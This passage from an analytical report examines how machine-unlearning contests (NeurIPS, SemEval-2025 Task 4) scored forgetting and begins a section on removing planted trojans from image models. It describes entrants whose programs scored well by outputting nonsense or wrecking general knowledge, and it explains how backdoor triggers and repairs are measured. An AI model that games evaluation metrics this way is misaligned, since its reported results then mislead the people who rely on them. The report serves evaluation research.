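Ahn and colleagues also noticed that the score compares whole populations of models, so a program needs to produce varied results. In one experiment they reset some of the network's layers before fine-tuning. When they chose the layers by a measure of importance, the program reset the same ones every time and scored 0.0486, slightly below the 0.0496 for fine-tuning alone in that series. Choosing the layers at random raised the score to 0.0617.

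Adding randomness is legitimate under this definition, because retrained models differ from one another and a method whose results all look alike is easy to recognise. But the contest exaggerated the need for randomness. To save computation, the organisers started all 512 edits from the same original model, while the 512 retrained models came from separate training runs. Each entrant's program therefore had to supply variation that would normally have come from training.

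Most leading programs damaged the model first and then repaired it by training on the retain set. The runner-up reset 30 per cent of the weights in the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns. The third-placed program added random noise to those layers, and the fifth transposed their weights, swapping rows and columns. The winning program instead pushed the model's answers for the forget set towards an even guess across all age groups. It then alternated between ordinary training on the retain set and training that made the outputs for forget-set photographs less like those for retain-set photographs.

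Six of the top eight programs never used the forget set, judging by the descriptions in Triantafillou and colleagues' report and in *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024). They destroyed part of what the model had learned about everybody and rebuilt it from the retain set, the data of the people who were not being forgotten. This is in effect a shortened retraining, so it unsurprisingly scores well on likeness to retrained models. It works only for owners who still have the retain set.

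### What the organisers found when they scored the entries again

After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues evaluated seven of the top eight methods more thoroughly, leaving out fifth place because they could not reproduce it. In the fullest version, they used 1,024 models of each kind, started every edit from its own original model, and repeated the procedure 20 times with fresh models. This takes about 41,000 training runs, compared with 513 for the contest's version.

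Triantafillou and colleagues also tried a version that trained 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models once and reused them in every repetition. The forgetting scores were similar and the order of the methods was the same. Only the contest's own version, which used a single original model, gave a noticeably different result. It underrated the winning program, although that program still came first. The researchers suggest it was underrated because it adds no random noise, so its results depend heavily on the model it starts from.

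The way the organisers chose the thresholds may also be flawed. They picked the best rule for each photograph using the same models on which they then counted its errors, so the chosen rule could reflect chance differences between the samples. Suppose that edited and retrained models have the same distribution, but that five of the 512 edited models and only one of the 512 retrained models lie above some high threshold. A rule that calls every model above the threshold edited has an FNR of 507/512 and an FPR of 1/512. The ratio (1 − FNR)/FPR is 5, so ε is about 1.6, and the photograph scores 0.125 points instead of 1. Even a second batch of retrained models, tested in place of the edited ones, might therefore score well below 1.

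To see how much this mattered, Triantafillou and colleagues chose the thresholds on one set of models and counted errors on another. The forgetting scores rose, as expected, but not by much. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, both in this test and when the number of models used to count errors changed. Resampling from a pool of 8,192 models of each kind approximated the full procedure fairly well with less than half the computation.

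These checks are encouraging, but they concern only the precision of one measure on one data set. A developer who accepts that measure can be fairly confident that the ranking of the leading methods on the face data was not due to chance in the scoring.

The ranking depends on how much weight utility receives. The fourth-placed program had the best forgetting score, but its score fell the most when the organisers multiplied by the utility ratios. It reset the smallest 99 per cent of the weights in the convolutional and fully connected layers, then trained on the retain set. The runner-up and third-placed programs kept high accuracy on the retain set but lost more on new faces. The final score combines forgetting and utility in one number, but a hospital that needs to preserve accuracy might prefer a different method from a company with very sensitive data.

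Measures that require less computation did not consistently agree with the forgetting score. Researchers often report the accuracy gap, the difference between the edited and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Fine-tuned models got 93.6 per cent of the forget set right and retrained models 85.6 per cent, a gap of 8 percentage points. Fine-tuning did badly on both measures, but several other methods had similar accuracy gaps and very different forgetting scores. Accuracy depends only on whether the most probable answer is correct, so it does not reflect the differences in confidence that could reveal that Anna's photograph was used in training.

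Triantafillou and colleagues also tried a simple membership inference attack, which compares the model's errors on the forget set with those on the test set. The competition methods again did better than fine-tuning, but they ranked differently than under the forgetting score, and the fourth-placed program no longer stood out. Even with 500 models of each kind, the uncertainty was too large for firm conclusions.

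### Whether the winners represent progress

Triantafillou and colleagues conclude that the competition brought substantial progress, because several entries beat fine-tuning and five published methods on both the forgetting score and the final score.

Triantafillou and colleagues tuned the published methods on the final score too, to offset the head start that entrants had from working towards it. For most of these methods, they tried three values for each of three settings and kept the best of the 27 combinations. This was more tuning than a normal user could do, because the score takes too much computation to run so often. But it adjusted only the settings, whereas Ahn and colleagues had used the score to design the method itself, including which layers to reset, which loss to minimise and how many times to repeat the cycle. Triantafillou and colleagues still describe the competition methods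 as having a strong advantage.

How far this undermines the claim depends on how good the measure is. If likeness to retrained models is the right goal and the score captures it well, then working to raise the score is working towards better unlearning. But part of the gain may come from peculiarities of the contest, such as the single original model or the particular mix of ages, and nobody can tell from the score alone how large that part is. The simple membership attack offers some independent support for the claim that the entries improve on fine-tuning, but much less for their ranking.

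In her talk, Triantafillou left open whether algorithms developed for one metric will work well on another. She also doubted that privacy, outdated data, planted behaviours and toxic outputs all require the same methods and measure of success. Resembling a retrained model is a natural goal for hiding that a person was ever in the data, but somebody who wants to correct the effect of mislabelled photographs may care only whether the resulting mistakes have gone.

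### What an average can hide

Before the contest, an entrant asked on the competition's mailing list whether the score would reflect an attacker who identifies some forget-set photographs with very few false alarms, or an attacker's average performance (Shen, 2023, *On Evaluation Framework*). Shen expected a trade-off between the two. The organisers in effect combined them. For each photograph, they took the strongest attack, and a rule with very few false alarms produces a large ε even if it catches only some of the edited models. They then averaged across photographs.

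That average can be the same for very different results. Suppose two programs each have to remove 400 photographs:

| Program | ε for each photograph | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 1.7 for all 400 | 0.125 |
| B | Below 0.5 for 50, above 6 for the other 350 | 0.125 |

Program A gives everyone the same moderate protection, while Program B protects 50 photographs very well and leaves 350 almost completely exposed. Most people who asked for deletion would be better off with A.

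The points scale also makes some improvements worth far more than others. A program gains 0.5 points if it reduces a photograph's ε from 0.6 to 0.4, but only about 0.015 points if it reduces another's from 6 to 3. An entrant who wants to climb the ranking should therefore work on photographs the model has nearly forgotten already.

The organisers had considered using the largest ε in the forget set instead. They rejected it because it was too pessimistic and would hardly distinguish between methods that all fail on their worst photograph. When they later added up each photograph's ε across 12 methods, the total for some photographs approached the maximum of about 72, which means that every method had failed on them.

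The methods also failed in different ways. Unlike other leading programs, the eighth-placed program left very few photographs with an ε above 4. It and the fourth-placed program had the two best forgetting scores, but the photographs that were hardest to forget were largely different for each. A company choosing between them would want to see the whole distribution of ε, especially if it had to answer to each customer individually.

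### What one output per photograph can miss

The definition covers everything about a model, including all its weights, but the score is computed only from the probability of the correct age group, for one photograph at a time. Any attack gives a lower bound on the true ε, so a high measured value proves that the edited models can be distinguished from retrained ones. A low value shows only that these threshold rules did not distinguish them.

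The score uses only one of the ten probabilities a model gives for each face, the one for the correct age group. An edited model might match a retrained model on that probability but distribute the rest in an unusual way. It might also be distinguishable from a retrained model on photographs outside the forget set, such as a new picture of someone who withdrew.

Scoring photographs separately misses evidence that builds up across pictures of the same person. Suppose ten pictures of Anna are in the forget set, and for each one an attacker finds an output that is e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as likely from an edited model as from a retrained one. Every picture could earn the full point. But if the ten outputs were independent, their ratios would multiply to e^4, or about 55 to 1. Pictures of the same person are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but an attacker who wants to know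 whether Anna's data was used still has good reason to combine the evidence.

The organisers had practical reasons for these limits. Comparing distributions over millions of weights is very hard, and they cite earlier research in which access to the weights did not always make an attack stronger. They left out rules with three or more thresholds because such rules might overfit the sample. They also expected others to improve on their attacks, and designed the scoring so that researchers could plug in new ones. Relearning tests and stronger attacks on individual examples can find traces that a threshold on one output misses.

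### The winners on other data

To see whether the methods would work on other data, Triantafillou and colleagues tested them on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes. To make the new task as similar to the old one as they could, they cut the collection to the size of the face data, removed all the images from chosen writers as they had done with people, and trained the same kind of network. The forget set had 467 images. They ran each method first with its settings from the face data, then with settings tuned over a small grid around those.

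Only some of the competition methods still beat the published ones. The fourth-placed program was by far the best without tuning and remained among the strongest with it. After light tuning, Random Label, an older method that trains the model on wrong labels for the forget set, did better than some of the competition's leading programs. The organisers found no good settings for the winning program in the grid they searched.

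The third-placed program could not run unchanged because its code contained fixed values for the number of age groups and their frequencies. The organisers had to replace that part with a standard formula. On the face data, they also put the program's repair stage into the two programs that had finished above it. The runner-up improved slightly and the winner got worse. The organisers had not retuned the combined programs, so this is weak evidence about the parts themselves, but it suggests that a high score can depend on the exact combination of parts and settings.

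Triantafillou and colleagues stress that a method which fails after light tuning might do well after more. Cadet and colleagues' benchmark helps to address this because they tuned far more thoroughly. They tested 18 methods, including the competition's top seven, on nine combinations of five image data sets and two types of network. For each method and combination, they tried 300 settings and ran the best one on ten separately trained models. They also managed to run the fifth-placed program.

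Their measures were simpler than the competition's. One was how closely the edited model's accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets matched a retrained model's. The other was how well the edited model resisted a basic membership inference attack. They sorted the methods into three groups on each measure. The table gives the number of combinations, out of nine, in which each method was in the best group.

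| Place in the competition | Accuracy close to retrained model | Resistance to basic attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning (baseline) | 8 | 6 |

The runner-up and the fifth-placed program did best overall, and both withstood a stronger attack in a further test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of objects and animals. On both measures, the winner was in the best group less often than plain fine-tuning. Cadet and colleagues conclude that the winner is less reliable across data sets and types of network. They had tuned it at length for each combination of data set and network, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the result.

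This does not show that the competition ranked its entries wrongly. Cadet and colleagues removed a random 10 per cent of the training data instead of 2 per cent, and their basic attack is much weaker than the competition's, which may be why fine-tuning looks so good. Counting groups also hides large differences. On CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 classes, the runner-up's program reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy to 38 per cent, while retrained models reached 55. Many users would prefer the winner's program there, since it kept accuracy at 55 per cent and the basic attack was right 54 per cent of the time, against 50 for chance.

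The benchmark also supports the decision to compare edited models with retrained ones. On CIFAR-100, the basic attack labelled about 10 per cent of the forget set as training data in all ten retrained models, although those models were trained without these images. An organiser who only counted the images labelled as training data would have blamed an unlearning method for the attack's own errors.

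### Later use of the metric

Few researchers can repeat the competition's evaluation. Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, could not use the face data because of its licence, so they ran the official scoring code on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested whether a developer can save time by excluding from the forget set images that had little influence on training. On CIFAR-10, the winning program's forgetting score was 0.019 with the full forget set and 0.021 without those images, and they concluded that excluding them did no discernible harm.

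However, they used only 20 models of each kind. With so few, the largest finite ε is about 2.9, which would still earn 0.031 points on the official scale. An average of 0.019 therefore suggests that the attacks separated many of the images perfectly even before the shortcut. A score this close to its minimum has little room to fall, so this kind of comparison would probably miss a further loss of protection.

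Georgiev, Park and colleagues also compare the outputs of edited and retrained models, but they use a different measure of distance, which they call KL divergence of margins. They describe the choice of distance as very important and subtle.

Others have used simpler scores because they take less computation. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026), in *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, tested unlearning on a newer type of image network. Two of the three had also co-written the competition report, which they cite as evidence that unlearning methods can be brittle across data sets and types of network, but they did not use its ε-based score. Their first measure takes the accuracy gap between the edited and retrained models on each of the forget, retain and test sets, subtracts each gap from 1, and multiplies the three results. Their second replaces the forget-set factor with one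 based on a membership inference attack.

The same method can score very differently under the two approaches. Fine-tuning had the lowest forgetting score in the organisers' analysis of the face data, but its accuracy gap of 8 points on the forget set would give it 0.92 out of 1 for that factor in the accuracy-based score.

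## Combined scores and metric gaming: forgetting sensitive text in SemEval-2025 Task 4

The NeurIPS organisers could compare each entry with hundreds of retrained models because their image network was small. For a language model, even one such comparison can require months of retraining on an enormous collection of text. Ramakrishna and colleagues considered this too expensive for SemEval-2025 Task 4. Instead, they ran several tests on each edited model and averaged the results into a score. Teams could raise that score in some ways that had little to do with removing anything from the model.

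### Documents, models and entries

The contest used three collections of short documents. The first had 393 stories, which the organisers generated with the language model Mixtral as a stand-in for copyrighted fiction. The second had 405 biographies of invented people, with birthdays, phone numbers, home and email addresses, and US Social Security numbers. The third had 589 Wikipedia biographies of real people.

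The organisers used invented stories because a model can learn about a real book from many sources. If a developer removes the Harry Potter novels, for example, the model may still be able to describe the plot because it learned it from Wikipedia articles and social media posts.

The models were two versions of OLMo, an open language model whose training data is public. One has 7 billion weights (7B) and the other 1 billion (1B). The organisers trained both further until they had memorised the documents. Half of each collection was the forget set and the other half was the retain set. In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) also released the data and both models as a benchmark for other researchers.

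Teams developed their programs on a public part of the data, and the organisers then ran them on private forget and retain sets. Each team could submit up to five programs, and only the best result from those that finished in time and kept enough utility counted. Because the organisers chose that result by its score on the private data, a team that submitted five different programs had some advantage from luck. The contest drew more than 100 submissions from 24 teams.

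The NeurIPS organisers had kept their attacks secret, but SemEval teams could download the scoring script and the data for the membership attack, according to the contest's website, *Unlearning sensitive content from Large Language Models*. Teams could therefore tune a program to the scoring formula on their own computers as often as they liked.

### The formula

The final score is the average of three numbers: a task score, a membership score and accuracy on a general knowledge test.

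The task score combines 12 measures of memorisation. In one test, the model receives the beginning of a document and has to continue it. The organisers measure how much the output overlaps with the real continuation using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both. In the other test, the model answers a question such as "What is this person's phone number?", and the organisers count exact matches. Two tests on three collections, each with a forget set and a retain set, make 12 measures. The organisers subtract the forget-set results from 1, so a higher number is always better, and take the harmonic mean:

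task score = 12 / (1/*s*₁ + 1/*s*₂ + … + 1/*s*₁₂)

A harmonic mean falls sharply if any one number is low. If 11 measures are 0.95 and one is 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.88 but the harmonic mean is 0.56. If any measure is 0, the task score is also 0.

For the membership score, the organisers used an attack based on loss, which is low when a model gives a text high probability. They compared memorised Wikipedia biographies from the forget set with similar biographies that the model had not seen. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the attack ranks a random memorised biography as more familiar than a random unseen one. It is 1 if the attack always gets the order right and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing. The score is highest when the AUC is 0.5:

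membership score = 1 − 2 · |AUC − 0.5|

The general knowledge test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The 7B model's accuracy was 0.494 before editing, and the organisers excluded any 7B entry whose accuracy was not above 0.371, three quarters of the original. They set no minimum for the 1B model, whose accuracy was already close to chance before editing.

### How the ranking changes with the formula

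The table shows the top five teams on the 7B model and SHA256, a team the organisers excluded for low MMLU accuracy. The last two columns give the final score recalculated, first as the average of the task score and MMLU alone, then as the harmonic mean of all three numbers.

| Team | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Official score | Without membership | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
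| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.635 | 0.646 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.708 | 0.125 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.635 | 0.281 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.436 | 0.351 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0.489 | 0 |
| SHA256 (excluded) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.620 | 0.518 |

AILS-NTUA won because of its membership score, which put it 0.27 points ahead of ZJUKLAB. The other two scores reduced that lead by 0.05. Without the membership score, ZJUKLAB would have won and AILS-NTUA would have tied with YNU for second place.

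AILS-NTUA's win does not depend on the exact weights, however. If the task score and MMLU count equally, ZJUKLAB beats it only when the membership score counts for less than about 8 per cent of the total. ZJUKLAB's rank is much less stable, since it drops to fourth under the harmonic mean. MMLU hardly affects the order of the five official teams because their accuracies differ by less than 0.05.

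On the 1B model, AILS-NTUA also came first, with 0.688 to SHA256's 0.652. Without the membership score, SHA256 would have led 0.608 to 0.603.

### What a ruined model would score

A program could damage the model so badly that it outputs random words whatever the input. The model would then reproduce nothing in the retain set, so its task score would be 0. It would treat memorised and unseen biographies alike, so its AUC would be about 0.5 and its membership score about 1. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.25. The final score would be (0 + 1 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.417.

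The team that officially came fourth on the 7B model scored only 0.376, so this useless model would have beaten it without the MMLU threshold. A program that returned the original model unchanged would score only about 0.165. Its task score would be 0 because nothing had been forgotten, and its membership score would be near 0 because the attack would nearly always succeed.

Two of the organisers' own baselines came close to the ruined model. The first, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training, so the model gives the forget set less and less probability. This has no natural stopping point, and the damage can spread to the model's other knowledge. SemEval lists its task score as 0, its membership score as 0.912, its MMLU accuracy as 0.269 and its final score as 0.394. The second, a variant that tries to keep the model close to the original, scored almost exactly the same. The organisers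 discarded both results because of the low MMLU accuracy.

Entrants produced similar models. Salas-Jimenez, López-Ponce and colleagues (2025), in *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained a copy of the model on the forget set, worked out how its weights had changed, and subtracted that change from the original. One resulting 7B model answered a question about an invented person's Social Security number with a string of unrelated words, including "Cont" four times. Two versions scored 0.399 and 0.406 with a task score of 0, and the MMLU threshold ruled them out. (The paper gives both a membership score of 0.475, but the totals only add up if it was 0.95.)

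The same method came sixth of 24 teams on the 1B model, where there was no threshold. Its task score was 0, its membership score 0.98 and its MMLU accuracy 0.269, for an overall score of 0.416, almost exactly that of the imaginary ruined model. The MMLU result is no evidence of damage, since the original 1B model did about as badly. But the task score of 0 means that the model failed completely on at least one of the 12 measures.

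P and Garlapati (2025), in *Cyber for AI at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, report a score of 0.409 on the 7B model and describe their results as promising. Their score is higher than the fourth-placed team's, but they are not in the official top five, probably because the organisers excluded them for low utility. Either a ruined model or a reasonably good one could score 0.409 in total, and only the three scores combined in that total can show which it is.

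### A model that kept the retain set and lost everything else

SHA256's model was not ruined in this sense. Its task score of 0.964 means that none of the 12 measures can have been below about 0.69, so it did well both at forgetting the documents it was meant to forget and at retaining the ones it was meant to keep. But its MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.275, only slightly better than guessing.

In *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Agrawal and Huang (2025) changed only the first layers of the network, where their experiments suggested that it stored facts about people. They think the program overfitted because the private data was about twice the size of the public data, but the published totals don't support this. Of the benchmark's 4,394 test examples, 2,780 are public, which leaves about 1,600 private.

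More likely, the retain set protects only what is in it. The program kept training the model on a few hundred stories and biographies, which did nothing to preserve its knowledge of chemistry or law. Agrawal and Huang's tests on the public data already showed this trade-off: changing more of each early layer raised the task score from 0.572 to 0.775 but lowered MMLU accuracy from 0.477 to 0.410.

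The threshold stopped this model from winning, but entrants who stayed above it had little reason to preserve more utility. A fall in MMLU accuracy from 0.494 to 0.372 lowers the final score by only 0.041, while raising the membership score from 0 to 1 adds 0.333. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, so a model at the threshold has lost half of its accuracy above chance.

Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams took advantage of this. They report that MMLU accuracies on the 7B model fell into two clusters, one on each side of the threshold, with most submissions above it. They take this as a sign that teams deliberately tuned their methods to stop unlearning before accuracy dropped too far.

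The evidence for this is thin. The top five teams had accuracies between 0.436 and 0.485, closer to the original model's accuracy than to the threshold. Two clusters could also appear without any tuning, because gradient ascent tends either to stay under control or to collapse. A careful developer would also stop before the model lost its general knowledge, even without a threshold.

### Two opposite meanings of a low membership score

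ZJUKLAB's membership score of 0.048 means that the AUC was either 0.976 or 0.024. An AUC of 0.976 would mean that the model had forgotten too little and still gave the memorised biographies higher probability than unseen ones. An AUC of 0.024 would mean that it had forgotten too much and gave the biographies far lower probability than unseen text.

Either result is bad for someone who wants to hide that their biography was in the training data. If the AUC is 0.024, an attacker only has to reverse the guess to be right 97.6 per cent of the time. The organisers therefore penalise both results, but a developer needs to know which fault the model has because the remedies are opposite.

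The organisers thought the model had forgotten too little, and took the low score as a sign that the information was still partly in the weights. The team's own paper suggests the opposite. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, trained one model that forgot too much and another that forgot too little, then merged their weights in the hope that the errors would cancel out.

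| Model | Task score | AUC | Membership score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot too much (team's test) | 0.968 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.431 |
| Forgot too little (team's test) | 0.659 | 0.818 | 0.364 | 0.491 |
| Merged (team's test) | 0.939 | 0.501 | 0.997 | 0.480 |
| Merged (official run) | 0.944 | Not published | 0.048 | 0.471 |

The official result looks much more like the model that forgot too much. That model also had a high task score and an almost identical membership score, while the model that forgot too little had a much lower task score. The similarity isn't proof, because a model can stop reproducing a text and still assign it unusually high probability. The organisers could have settled the question by publishing the AUC.

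The table also shows that the membership score can vary widely between evaluations. Merging scored a nearly perfect 0.997 on the team's data but 0.048 on the organisers' data. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two data sets differed. They had also compared five ways of merging and several settings on their own data and kept the best. The final scores of the five ways ranged from 0.244 to 0.806 there, and some of the best one's advantage may have been specific to that data.

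The AILS-NTUA team saw similar swings. In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) split the forget set into small chunks and made the model unlearn them one after another, mixing in retain-set examples to keep it stable. The AUC was 0.94 with four passes over each chunk and 0.29 with seven, which would give membership scores of 0.12 and 0.58. Somewhere between four and seven passes, the AUC must cross 0.5.

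A team can therefore get a high membership score by stopping at the right moment. Under the rules, it could submit five programs that differed only in the number of passes and keep whichever scored best in the organisers' private run. Nothing in the published papers suggests that a team did this, but a difference of 0.46 in the membership score changes the final score by 0.15.

An AUC of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the model treats each biography like an unseen one. Suppose that half the biographies in the forget set look more familiar to the model than every unseen biography, and the other half look less familiar than all of them. The AUC is then 0.5 and the membership score is 1, but an attacker who looked for unusual values in both directions would identify every biography in the forget set. An unlearning method could produce this pattern by forgetting some biographies too much and others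 too little.

### What the membership attack can detect

Michael Duan and co-authors, whose framework the organisers used, reported in 2024 that membership attacks on language models did barely better than guessing in most of the settings they tried. A model is typically trained on each passage only once or a few times, among billions of others, so training on a single passage has little effect on the model's loss for that passage.

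The attacks can also appear to work when they don't. Xu and colleagues, citing Duan's study and another by Matthieu Meeus and co-authors, point out that the training texts and the unseen texts may differ in date or subject. If the training texts are from 2020 and the unseen texts from 2024, for example, an attack may only be detecting the difference in dates.

SemEval's organisers made the attack easier by training the models until they had memorised the documents. Premptis and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.94 after four passes, which shows that the attack can recognise memorised text. So if the attack fails to distinguish the two groups, the strong memorisation has gone, though a weaker trace may remain.

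Xu and colleagues ran the attack on the original OLMo, before the organisers had made it memorise anything, and found an AUC of 0.46. According to the organisers, the Wikipedia biographies came from OLMo's original training data and the comparison biographies did not. If so, the attack failed to detect text that the model had trained on. An edited model with the same AUC would get a membership score of 0.92, even though the biographies had influenced it before the contest began.

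Xu and colleagues instead describe the biographies as newer than OLMo's training data. If they are right, a model that has never seen the biographies scores 0.92, and an entrant can beat that score by making its model less like one that never saw them. The organisers compiled the data, so they are more likely to be right about its origin. On either account, a membership score close to 1 is not good evidence that a model resembles one that never saw the biographies.

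The attack also covers only one of the three collections, the Wikipedia biographies. The stories and the invented people's phone numbers therefore have no effect on the membership score, which makes up a third of the final score.

### Nonsense that counts as forgetting

A model that has never seen a document can still guess some of the words in it. Given a biography that broke off after "Her home", one of Salas-Jimenez and colleagues' 7B models continued with "address is" and an invented address in San Diego. This is the desired result, because the answer is fluent and reveals nothing about the real entry.

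But the formula penalises the model's answer. The real continuation has 18 words, counting each part of a number separately, and the answer shares three of them in the same order: "address", "is" and "San". ROUGE-L can be calculated in several ways. Calculated as the share of the real text recovered, the overlap is about 0.17, which gives a forgetting measure of 0.83, while a string of random digits would have scored 1.

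The effect on the task score can be considerable. Suppose a perfectly retrained model's output has an overlap of 0.25 with each of the three kinds of forget-set document, only because English sentences resemble one another, and the model scores 1 on the other nine measures. Its task score is 12/(9 + 3/0.75), or 0.923. A model that outputs nonsense for the forget set but is otherwise the same scores 1.

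The leading entries seem to have gone in this direction. On the invented biographies, AILS-NTUA scored 0.986 on the forgetting measure for completions, which means an average overlap of 0.014. These biographies follow a standard pattern, so a model that had learned the pattern from the retain set would probably repeat at least a few stock phrases.

The outputs confirm the suspicion. Premptis and colleagues show that their model answered a question about an invented person's birth date with "252525252525…". It did better on another question from the forget set, saying that a character in a story was a scientist when he was an aspiring chef. Both answers count as complete forgetting. Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that the winning model could produce garbage in response to some prompts.

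ZJUKLAB's model had the same problem, and it spread well beyond the forget set. The model answered "6 6 6 6…" both when asked for an email address and when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Xu and colleagues asked it 50 simple general knowledge questions worded like those in the forget set. The original model scored 0.88 on them and the edited model scored 0.35. The edited model's accuracy on MMLU in the team's tests was still 0.480.

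The utility measure had missed most of this damage. Each MMLU question comes with four answers to choose from, so a model can do well on the test and still be unable to write an answer of its own, a fault many users would notice within minutes.

Low overlap doesn't guarantee that private information is gone, either. Xu and colleagues note that a long answer may have little in common with the expected text and still contain somebody's email address. Exact matching has a similar weakness. If the expected answer is a phone number and the model replies with a sentence containing it, the answer counts as wrong, and the organisers would record the number as forgotten.

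### What the winners failed to keep

The leading entries did much better on the forget set than on the retain set. AILS-NTUA scored above 0.95 on every forgetting measure, but its completions of retained stories had an overlap of only 0.493 with the originals, and it answered about a quarter of the questions on those stories incorrectly. The overlap for retained Wikipedia biographies was 0.556. The entry did almost perfectly on the invented biographies, which mostly require short factual answers.

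The organisers' table of separate results appears to swap the ZJUKLAB and YNU rows. The harmonic mean of the 12 measures listed under ZJUKLAB is 0.834, which is YNU's official task score, and the harmonic mean of those under YNU is 0.944, which is ZJUKLAB's. The harmonic means of the other three rows match their official scores. If the labels are swapped, ZJUKLAB kept far more of the retain set than the table shows, with measures between 0.749 and 0.984, and YNU had the larger losses, including an accuracy of 0.527 on questions about the stories.

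Whether such losses matter depends on the use. A publisher who wants a story removed may not care whether the model can still recite other stories word for word. But the retain set is also the contest's only check on whether a program can separate two very similar groups of documents. If a company receives a deletion request from one customer, it still has to answer questions about the others, so a program that also damages the model's knowledge of similar documents would be a poor choice.

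### Deliberate gaming and ordinary optimisation

A team deliberately games a metric if it makes a change to gain points, knowing that the change does not help remove the sensitive text. The published papers contain little sign of this. Agrawal and Huang report the fall in their model's MMLU accuracy. Premptis and colleagues print nonsensical answers next to good ones, and Xu and colleagues devote a section to the faults of their method and of the metrics. The only hint of intent is the organisers' suspicion about the MMLU threshold, which the accuracies they published do not support.

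Xu and colleagues attribute the nonsense to the training method, which keeps pushing a model away from the right answer without ever showing it a better one. Repeating a digit is an easy way to avoid the right answer, especially since many answers about the invented people consist of digits. The formula gives such answers full marks, and teams keep the settings that score well. Every step looks like normal engineering, and a rule against cheating would not have prevented the result.

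Combining all three scores with a harmonic mean would fix part of the problem. A ruined model would score 0, and SHA256 would have finished behind AILS-NTUA even without a threshold. But "252525252525…" would still count as perfect forgetting, because the measures themselves are flawed. To correct them, the organisers would need to know how a model answers when it has never seen the document.

For the Wikipedia biographies, finding out would mean repeating OLMo's original training. For the stories and the invented people, it would have taken much less computing, because these documents did not exist when OLMo was first trained. The organisers could have trained the original OLMo on the retain set alone and used its answers as the standard. They had considered this procedure as a way entrants might cheat.

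## Removing planted backdoors: the IEEE competition and the TrojAI programme

The SemEval organisers could not say how their models would have answered if they had never been trained on the forget set. Organisers of a trojan contest have an easier job because they plant the behaviour themselves. They know the trigger and the answer it is meant to produce, so they can run a repaired model on inputs containing the trigger and count how often the trojan still works. They also know the correct answer for each input, so they do not need a retrained model for comparison.

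### Three measures for one trojan

The organisers test each model on two sets of inputs, one normal and one with the trigger added. Clean accuracy is the share of normal inputs that the model answers correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, and poisoned accuracy is the share for which it gives the correct answer.

A low attack success rate does not guarantee high poisoned accuracy. Take the age predictor that answers "over 60" whenever a face has a yellow sticker on the cheek. Two teams each repair a copy, and the organisers test both copies on people under 60, with these invented results:

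| Model | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Poisoned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 92% | 99% | 1% |
| Team A's repair | 90% | 1% | 88% |
| Team B's repair | 90% | 1% | 35% |

Both teams have almost eliminated the answer "over 60". But Team B's model still puts 64 per cent of the stickered faces in some other wrong age group. For a teenager who wears the sticker to get past an age check at a shop, "30 to 39" works just as well as "over 60". Team B may have trained the model to avoid answering "over 60" when it detects the sticker, without teaching it to ignore the sticker.

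The ideal attack success rate is slightly above zero, because even an untampered model will sometimes mistake a 58-year-old for someone over 60, with or without a sticker. A rate of zero could mean that the repair has made the model less likely to answer "over 60" in general.

### The IEEE competition's near-perfect winner

The IEEE competition evaluated entries on all three measures. According to the IEEE Computer Society, the winning team, from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, achieved a poisoned accuracy of 98.14 per cent and an attack success rate of 0.12 per cent. The remaining 1.74 per cent of triggered inputs must have received a different wrong answer.

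These figures show little sign of the planted trojans. If an ordinary model choosing among ten possible answers were wrong 1.86 per cent of the time, and its errors were evenly spread, it would give each wrong answer to about 0.2 per cent of inputs. The attacker's answer came up less often than that. The announcement does not give the winner's clean accuracy, but a model that does so well on triggered inputs is unlikely to do much worse on normal ones.

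Only six of the 44 teams beat the published baseline methods. The organisers also found that many classic methods overcorrect, damaging useful parts of the model along with the trojan. They think researchers have tended to miss this because they do not normally measure poisoned accuracy.

Many techniques also work only on certain data sets or model designs. For both reasons, the announcement concludes that a general approach to repairing neural networks is not advisable for now. It does not report whether the winning program has the same limitation.

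A later review suggests that the problem is widespread. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) examined 183 papers on backdoor defences. Over 73 per cent of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, while only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection of photographs. Researchers had almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it and designed the trojan to survive it. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, Abad and colleagues found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the data, the type of network and the attack. A team's rank on one collection of poisoned models is therefore weak evidence of how its program would do on another.

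### How TrojAI scored removal

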